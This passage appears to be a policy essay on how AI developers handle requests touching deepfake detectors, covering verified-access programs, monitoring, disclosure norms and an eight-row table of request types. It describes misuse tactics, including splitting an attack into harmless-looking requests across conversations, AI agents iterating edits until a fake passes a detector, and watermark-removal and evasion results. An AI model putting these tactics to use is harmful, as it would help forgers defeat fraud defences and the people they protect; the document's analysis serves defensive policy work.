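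Safe completion suits text better than pictures because the model can leave a risky detail out of a written diagnosis, while a retouched portrait has no such part to remove. Someone who sees only the request and the portrait also has little reason to call it unsafe. OpenAI's tests show that the method can reduce needless refusals in general, but they can't show whether general advice would be enough for an engineer to repair a detector.

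### Verified access

A company can also vet users instead of trying to infer their purpose from their messages. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through a program it launched as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls Daybreak Access, according to its support page. The program has two tiers, Blue and Red. Organizations that apply have to provide identification, describe their professional use and answer any further questions. OpenAI acknowledges on the application form that these measures won't prevent all misuse, and says they work together with its other safeguards.

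Individuals must pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. These requirements protect against thieves as well as dishonest members, because a stolen password alone won't open an account with looser safeguards.

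OpenAI mostly checks institutions when it decides who may use GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research. It limited the June version to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with beneficial aims and strong security and governance (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). In September, it opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide (update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

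OpenAI has also tried to widen access for particular groups. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. A biodefense program launched in May serves vetted developers and US government partners. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* gives the reason for it, which is that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage. Whether such programs achieve that depends on how much misuse they prevent and how many honest applicants they turn away, which can't be determined from their entry rules alone.

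A version for media forensics would have to establish who the applicant is, what work they do, and which detectors they may attack. Identity is harder to check here than in other fields because the applicants to worry about are people who defeat identity checks. If an AI company relied on an ID photo and a selfie, someone like the Dutch fraudster might get in with forgeries and then use the model to improve them. A video call would help less than it once did, so the company might want to check with the applicant's employer, using contact details it found itself.

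Permission could be easier to check. The bank's engineer could prove control of a detector by placing a code from the AI company on the server that runs it. An outside tester could provide the owner's written consent. The AI company could then loosen its safeguards for that detector alone and keep its other limits, such as the ban on sexual deepfakes. Access should also expire, because people change jobs.

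Many newsrooms don't own the detectors they use, so they couldn't pass an ownership test. They mostly need to know when to distrust a result, and a lower tier of access could give them detailed explanations without attack code. Fact-checking organizations already know many of the people who do this work and could vouch for them. Chandra and colleagues run a small version of such a system for their collection of deepfakes.

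The cost would still fall disproportionately on small applicants. OpenAI's cybersecurity program requires customers, except some government bodies, to cover third-party claims that arise from using their access in violation of its terms, without the usual limits on their liability. A bank has lawyers and insurance for this, but a freelance journalist or a two-person research group probably doesn't and may decide not to apply.

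Handing over identification is risky for some journalists, particularly if their government wants to know what they are investigating. Waiting for approval is also a problem, because a newsroom may have only hours to judge a suspected fake. And a researcher who wants to test a commercial detector without the vendor's consent couldn't prove permission, even though independent tests have found weaknesses that vendors' own figures don't reveal. A program for media forensics could reduce these problems by capping liability, sponsoring small groups and letting universities or press associations confirm an applicant's work without passing on every name. But each exception would also give forgers another way to gain access.

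### Harmless requests that add up

A model can judge every message correctly and still help with an attack, because a user can divide the work into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues call this request segmentation and give the example of GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Their framework rates one request at a time, so they recommend combining it with controls that assess several requests together.

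The Hanyang researchers similarly split the task, asking for a critique of a fake face in one conversation and an edit in another. Many honest people make each of those requests. Safe completion has the same weakness, since a user can collect partial answers and combine them. Verified access reduces the number of people who might try this, but a dishonest employee can pass every check.

A company has to connect messages over time to notice the pattern. OpenAI already does some of this. It says it protects against cyber abuse with trained refusals, automatic filters and detection after the conversation. SC Media reports that when OpenAI considers action against a user, it combines automated and human review and looks at how severe the behavior is and whether it has happened before. The stricter setting in GPT-6 Astra also depends on the company having flagged the user in some way.

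For detectors, a monitor might flag an account that asks what looks fake about a face and later edits the same face, or one that uploads dozens of slightly different versions of a portrait. It might also flag an account that retouches ID-style photographs of many people, although passport photographers do this as well as identity thieves.

Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag honest users. Suppose a million accounts retouch portraits in a month and 100 belong to forgers. A monitor that catches 80% of the forgers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 80 forgers and about 1,000 honest users. If employees reviewed each flagged account, they would look through the private pictures of more than twelve honest people for every forger they found.

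Those pictures and messages can be sensitive. A journalist might upload unpublished footage that identifies a source, and a victim of a sexual deepfake might upload it to ask how to prove it is fake. To connect requests made weeks apart, the company has to keep some record of them, and hackers could steal that record or a court could order the company to hand it over. People who know this may stop asking, and some of the people a detector is supposed to protect are among those with the most to lose from exposure.

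The company could store a fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself. A fingerprint is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone makes small changes to the image. The company could delete the code after a few weeks and let employees open a conversation only after two separate warning signs. The fingerprint would be enough to connect a critique with an edit of the same face. But a heavily edited portrait might no longer match, and a patient forger could wait until the company had deleted the code.

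A forger can also get the critique from one company and the edit from another, or do the editing with a model on a personal computer, so no single company would see both steps. Companies could catch some of these forgers by sharing their fingerprints or lists of suspicious accounts, but a customer wrongly flagged by one company might then lose access to all of them.

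## Which particular requests should be helped, limited or refused?

Monitoring can connect messages over time, but a model still has to respond to each one as it arrives. The eight requests below, in rising order of risk, show where a developer could set limits.

The table compares three simplified policies. Under a permissive policy, the model helps unless the request or the user reveals a harmful purpose. Under a restrictive policy, it refuses anything that might noticeably help someone evade detectors. Under a verified-access policy, it gives everyone general help and reserves the rest for users the company has checked. The last column is partly judgment, because nobody has tested these policies on requests about detectors.

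| Request | Permissive | Restrictive | Verified access | Answer the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a detector on public data | Help | Help | Help everyone | Help |
| Measure it under compression and on new generators | Help | Give overall rates only | Help everyone | Help |
| Explain published failure modes to a student | Help | Name the problems without explaining them | Help everyone | Help |
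| Say why a supplied picture looks fake | List the flaws | Give a verdict without reasons | Verdict for everyone, flaws for professionals | List the flaws for everyone, but don't coach someone through successive versions |
| Write attack code against the user's own detector | Write it | Refuse and suggest published test images | Write it after proof of control | Help with published attacks; ask for proof of control before writing new ones |
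| Build a reusable tool that attacks many detectors | Write it | Refuse | Write it for approved testers | Help everyone measure; keep the tool for approved testers |
| Strip a provenance mark | Write the remover | Refuse | Help the mark's owner and approved testers | Refuse removal to the public, but help test and replace marks |
| Make a named person's fake pass a named service | Refuse, because the purpose is clear | Refuse | Refuse, except in an authorized test | Refuse |

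### Training, measuring and teaching

The model should fully help a team that wants to train a detector. The team needs working code, a sensible split between training and test files, and checks that the detector isn't relying on shortcuts. A forger could use the finished detector to test fakes, but can already download good detectors. Shahjahan and colleagues, for example, released six with instructions for running them.

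Publicly available data can still come with conditions. Applicants for *FaceForensics++*, a collection of manipulated faces used in many of the experiments described earlier, fill out a form and wait for approval. The terms of use in the Technical University of Munich's *FaceForensics, FaceForensics++, and DeepFakes Detection Dataset* allow only non-commercial research and education, so a model helping a bank should warn it to use a different dataset. Applicants for *VideoForensicsHQ*, another collection of manipulated face videos, must say who they are and why they want the data. A model can help write such an application, but it shouldn't help invent a research project to get one approved.

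Measuring the detector gives the team its detection and false positive rates under each condition. An evader who saw the results would learn which conditions the detector handles worst, so the team should keep the results private if the detector protects something valuable. But the model mostly runs files through a program and counts mistakes. A restrictive policy would have it give only overall rates, which would hide the weakness the team needs to fix.

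A student who asks about published failure modes needs to know what causes them, how researchers measured them and how far the results apply. *XPlainVerse* (2026), a very large benchmark for detectors that explain their verdicts, acknowledges that examples of detector failures could help people make fakes that are harder to detect, so its license limits it to non-commercial academic research. That precaution is reasonable because a forger could search the collection for patterns, but a general explanation of why detectors struggle with new generators contains no such examples. If the student then asks how to get a particular picture past a particular detector, the model should treat that as a new and riskier request.

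### Saying why a supplied picture looks fake

A moderator, a journalist or the person in a picture may want to know why it looks fake, and they can't check a verdict that comes without reasons. Someone trying to evade detection could use a list of flaws to fix the picture, but Kim and colleagues found that adding such a list to a plain request for a better picture helped little. The evidence therefore favors having the model describe the flaws to anyone who asks and say how uncertain it is about them.

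A verified-access policy would give the detailed answer only to professionals. Google does something similar with its watermark, SynthID. Its announcement of *SynthID Detector* describes a portal that shows which parts of a picture are most likely to carry the watermark. The *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limits the portal to active journalists and verification professionals with a work email address, and directs everyone else to a simpler check in the Gemini app.

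Restricting detail makes sense for a hidden watermark, because a map of it might help someone remove it, but less sense for a badly drawn hand, which anyone can see. Requiring a work email address would also exclude many freelancers.

Explaining a deepfake's flaws once may be harmless, but a forger could fix them, upload the new version and ask again until the model found none. A long series of such critiques might help the forger more than the ones Kim and colleagues tested.

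The model can still answer the first question, because explaining one picture helps someone decide whether to trust it. It could decline to rank successive versions of the same face by how real they look, since that mostly helps the person making them. But a film studio refining a digital character would want the same help, so the limit should apply only to pictures that resemble ID photographs or appear to show a real person.

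### What forensic researchers release and what they withhold

Forensic researchers who publish an attack must also decide how much of it to release. Security conferences encourage openness but allow exceptions. In 2026, USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, expected authors to share their code and data but allowed them to withhold an attack that people could misuse before defenders had deployed a defense. It also required an ethics statement and warned that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

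USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, strongly encourages an ethics statement but doesn't require one. Authors must explain why they withhold any material, and "adversarial risk" is an acceptable reason. The organizers ask them to show withheld material to reviewers in confidence where possible, so an attack can get some outside scrutiny without being made public. ACM CCS, another security conference, follows the 2026 USENIX ethics policy. It adds that approval from an institution's ethics board isn't always enough to show that research is ethical.

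Researchers use these exceptions in different ways, and some release only part of their work. Researchers who studied attacks on face recognition plan to release only the minimal code needed to reproduce their results (*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, 2026). Researchers who examined the traces that watermark removal leaves behind released their scores and evaluation scripts but withheld the watermark keys (*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, 2026).

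Some researchers share sensitive material on request with people they have vetted. *JECA^2* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack that makes a detector label a fake as real and justify the error. Qian plans to notify the detectors' developers first, publish the evaluation scripts and defenses, and share the attack code only with verified researchers who accept a responsible-use agreement. *Generating Attribution Reports for Manipulated Facial Images* (2024) offers its forged faces to vetted academics, who can lose access if they misuse the data, but doesn't disclose the editing tools.

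A third approach is to delay full access. The watermark study *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes notifying the designers of the affected watermarks before release and withholding the most effective removal settings for 90 days. Chandra and colleagues plan to stop vetting applicants for their deepfake collection in May 2027, when they expect generators to have advanced enough that the risk will be much lower. The collection will probably also be less useful to defenders by then.

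Delay works best when somebody can use the time to fix the problem. For *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers got permission from the Gmail team before confirming that their attack worked on Gmail's malware classifier. They then helped develop a fix, and the attacks no longer work on the deployed system. They still withheld the attack code, though universities can ask for it.

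Ninety days may be too short for a watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its own watermark, calls the training needed to resist worst-case attacks "largely unsolved" and says perfect security may be infeasible.

Capable AI models also make withholding code less effective. Qian's paper sets out the attack step by step, so a coding agent might be able to rebuild the program from the text. A model that implemented any paper a user uploaded would undo the author's decision to withhold the code, without the author's knowledge. If attack code is available only on request, the model can suggest contacting the author and help with the evaluation in the meantime.

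### Attack code for the user's own detector

The owner of a new defense needs code for an attack designed against it, because published test images can't show whether the defense would survive one. An evader who asked for the same code would get a program that works on any detector they have a copy of, and could then try the altered pictures on other detectors.

The closest precedent is a free toolkit from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, which Geradts (2026) describes in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. Every camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures, and examiners use this pattern to link a photograph to a camera. Researchers have known since 2011 that someone could copy the pattern from a person's public photographs into another picture, even a synthetic one. An examiner who relied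 on the pattern alone would then attribute the picture to that person's camera.

The toolkit includes both the attack and a detector for it. In 100 trials with simulated sensors, the attack always produced a convincing match. The detector caught every forgery at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered images; a conventional fixed threshold would have wrongly flagged 13%. Examiners can use the toolkit to test both their original method and the detector, though Geradts warns that thresholds from simulated sensors don't carry over to real cases.

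Geradts argues that withholding the code wouldn't stop a motivated forger and would only prevent examiners from checking their own conclusions. That is persuasive for skilled forgers, who have had 15 years to build the attack themselves, but less so for others, because Geradts also says that existing versions of the code are scattered and largely unavailable. The toolkit reduces the risk by including only the published attack, with nothing that finds targets and no refinements for getting past the detector. Geradts used Claude for part of the programming, so an AI model has already helped with a project of this kind.

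A model should help attack a detector that the user supplies if the method is already public and the aim is to measure how often the detector fails. If the user wants a new attack designed to defeat a new defense, the model should first ask for proof that the user controls the detector, because the attack may be the only one that works against that defense.

Ownership is a weak safeguard, because anyone can download a free detector. But an attack built on one detector usually works poorly against others, as Mamede and colleagues found. The model can also write code that reports detection rates and discards the altered pictures. A competent programmer could change that code in a minute, but would also have the least need for the model's help.

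A forger who guesses which public model a bank's detector was built from could be much better at evading it. An AI model should therefore treat a request for attack code designed to work on unseen detectors as a request for a reusable tool, even if the user owns the detector used to develop it.

### A reusable tool that attacks many detectors

Benchmark organizers and large buyers want to compare many detectors using a tool that runs the same attacks on each. A forger wants the same tool because its attacks might work on a detector the forger knows nothing about.

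Such tools are already public. For *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched forums, photography tutorials and other websites for advice on image processing, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old AI model, turn the advice into programs. It produced working programs from 156 of 169 distinct ideas, and the researchers released all 156. They write in their ethics statement that the collection is for authorized defensive research, but anyone can download it.

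They tested the programs on 105 synthetic images and six detectors. For each detector, they counted only the images it had originally caught. Depending on the detector, the most effective program got 25% to 100% of those images past it, while the average program got 3% to 23% past. These figures overstate how often a single try would work, because each program had up to five tries per image and needed only one to succeed.

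The researchers also combined eight of the most effective programs. For every detector, more than 80% of the images got past with at least one combination, but the combination that worked could differ from image to image. Finding it could take up to 1,275 attempts per image, and the forger would need to see the detector's answer each time. If a bank locked the forger out after three failures, they could try only about 0.2% of those versions. The 80% figure would probably also be lower on new images, because the researchers picked the eight programs by their results on the same images.

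The results suggest that refusing to write such a tool is still worthwhile, even though 156 programs are free and an old model wrote them. Those programs are mostly ineffective, so the forger still has the hard part, which is knowing what will work on a detector they can't test freely. A tool that solved that problem would add a lot to what is public. Defenders would gain less from it, because they can run the public programs on their own detectors as often as they like. USENIX's guidelines also say that researchers can't justify a risky procedure just by pointing to earlier work that used it, because circumstances change.

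The model can therefore help anyone compare detectors by writing code that loads published test images, runs many detectors at comparable thresholds and reports the differences. It should reserve help with attacking detectors for approved testers, as Qian and the Gmail researchers do with their code.

This would slow down a doctoral student whose university isn't in any access program. The student could still use the public collections, which are enough for most comparisons, and a supervisor could vouch for work that needs more. The delay is a real drawback for a student developing a new transferable attack, and the reason to accept it is how useful the attack would be to forgers, not any suspicion of students.

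### Stripping a provenance mark

People have honest reasons to remove a provenance mark. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) cites TrustMark, a watermark whose designers included a removal function so that an editor could replace the old mark after a legitimate change instead of adding a second one. Watermark designers also need to know what their marks survive, and platforms need to know whether their own compression destroys them. But removing the mark would also give an evader a fake that is no longer marked as synthetic.

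People can already remove watermarks without an AI model's advice. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks without spoiling the picture, and other research in which basic edits weakened SynthID. The method in *MarkNull* (2026) needs no information about the watermark or access to its detector. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that tools advertised as removing SynthID already circulate online.

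These facts reduce what an evader gains from a model's help, but few ordinary users gain from it either. An invisible watermark doesn't spoil a picture, so people rarely need to remove one unless they want to hide where the picture came from. Because the public benefits so little, even a small share of evaders among those asking justifies refusing to write or run a remover.

An honest photographer may have a good reason to want an AI mark removed. If someone uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a genuine photograph, the file may end up with a mark that leads viewers to dismiss it as fake. Removing the mark would solve that problem but hide a real edit. It would be better for the model to explain how to keep the original file and attach a signed record of what changed.

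Metadata needs separate treatment because it can include a location or a name. A journalist protecting a source should get help removing those details from a photograph. The model can do this and leave in place any label showing that AI made or altered the picture.

The model can help anyone test whether a watermark survives ordinary compression and resizing, and can help an editor use the removal function that the watermark's owner provides. It should limit stronger removal methods to the owner and approved testers. A company could make access to these methods conditional on two practices from published research. The experiments in *Hide&Seek* (2026) involved no live commercial service, and the MarkNull team says it will report its findings to Google's security team.

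### Getting a named person's fake past a named service

The last request is for a picture or video of a particular person that will pass a specific check, such as a particular bank's selfie check. Fulfilling it would give an evader nearly everything needed for that part of the fraud. A model should refuse even under a permissive policy, because the request makes the purpose clear whether or not the user states it.

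A defender rarely needs this exact output. The bank needs to know how often fakes get through, which it can measure on a test copy of its system using the faces of consenting employees. An outside tester can do the same with the bank's permission. The Gmail study followed the right order, with permission before the attack and a fix before publication. Even in an authorized test, the bank can make the fakes itself while the model writes the code that runs the trial and records the results.

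Some companies will never give permission, and a vendor with a poor product has a strong reason to refuse. But USENIX doesn't rule out experiments on live services without consent. It expects researchers to consider the harm to the service and its other users, look for less risky methods and keep the experiment small.

A model could help with some of these experiments, such as submitting published fakes to a commercial detection service and counting how many it misses, if the service's terms allow it or the researcher can justify breaking them. This measures the product without tuning a fake to defeat it or requiring a deepfake of someone who hasn't agreed to appear. Sending a fake to a bank's live identity check is unsafe without the bank's consent, whatever the research purpose, because a successful attempt could open an account in someone else's name.

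### Features that change the answer

Most of the risky features in that request are harmless on their own, and the danger comes from combining a real person, a finished file and a live target. A model should normally help a moderator who uploads a politician's deepfake and asks why it looks fake, even though the picture shows a real person. It should normally also help someone who wants a finished file of a retouched portrait, or a photographer who checks a picture on a live public detection site.

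Ownership of the detector matters most when a user asks why it missed a fake. In the lighting example, the model should name the trace that the detector relies on if the user has shown that they control the detector. If the user has only a portrait and a score, the model can instead describe tests that would reveal whether the detector relies too heavily on one trace. The engineer can run those tests and find the cause. A forger without a copy of the detector usually can't, unless the bank allows unlimited attempts. The general answer therefore helps the defender more than the evader, even though the model doesn't know which of them is asking.

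Measurements are usually safer to provide than finished files that fool a detector, but a very detailed measurement can show someone how to evade it. From a detection rate of 11%, an owner can see that something is wrong, but nobody can use that figure to get a fake picture accepted. A list showing how each small edit changed one portrait's score is much closer to instructions for evasion. The owner may need that list to repair the detector, so the model should produce it, but only if the user controls the detector.

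Using imaginary faces makes a test collection safer, because a leak would harm nobody in the pictures. A reusable attack is just as dangerous when it is demonstrated on imaginary faces. A developer should therefore be more willing to help create test images if the people in them don't exist, but shouldn't treat imaginary faces in a tool's demonstration as a reason to help build it.

Tuning an attack to a live target raises the risk because it can defeat protections that depend on limited access. *SynthID-Image* mentions restricting how many queries a detector accepts per second and giving some software only to trusted customers. Such limits leave a forger with few attempts, but a model that interpreted each failure would help the forger learn more from each attempt, which general advice about detectors doesn't do.

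An agent that runs the whole process can make a modest request much more dangerous. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents choosing and combining attacks on deepfake detectors outperformed the existing automated methods tested. In a chat, the user has to run each attempt, report the result and decide what to try next. That takes some skill and gives the model several chances to notice what the user is trying to do. A user who can tell an agent to keep editing a picture until it passes the detector needs much less skill.

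Defenders also benefit from running an agent overnight. The agent can work safely on a copy of the detector inside the owner's systems, with test images, a fixed number of attempts and a report of detection rates at the end. If a step would send altered files to an outside service, the agent should skip it unless someone has shown that the service's owner agreed, and tell the user exactly what it skipped.
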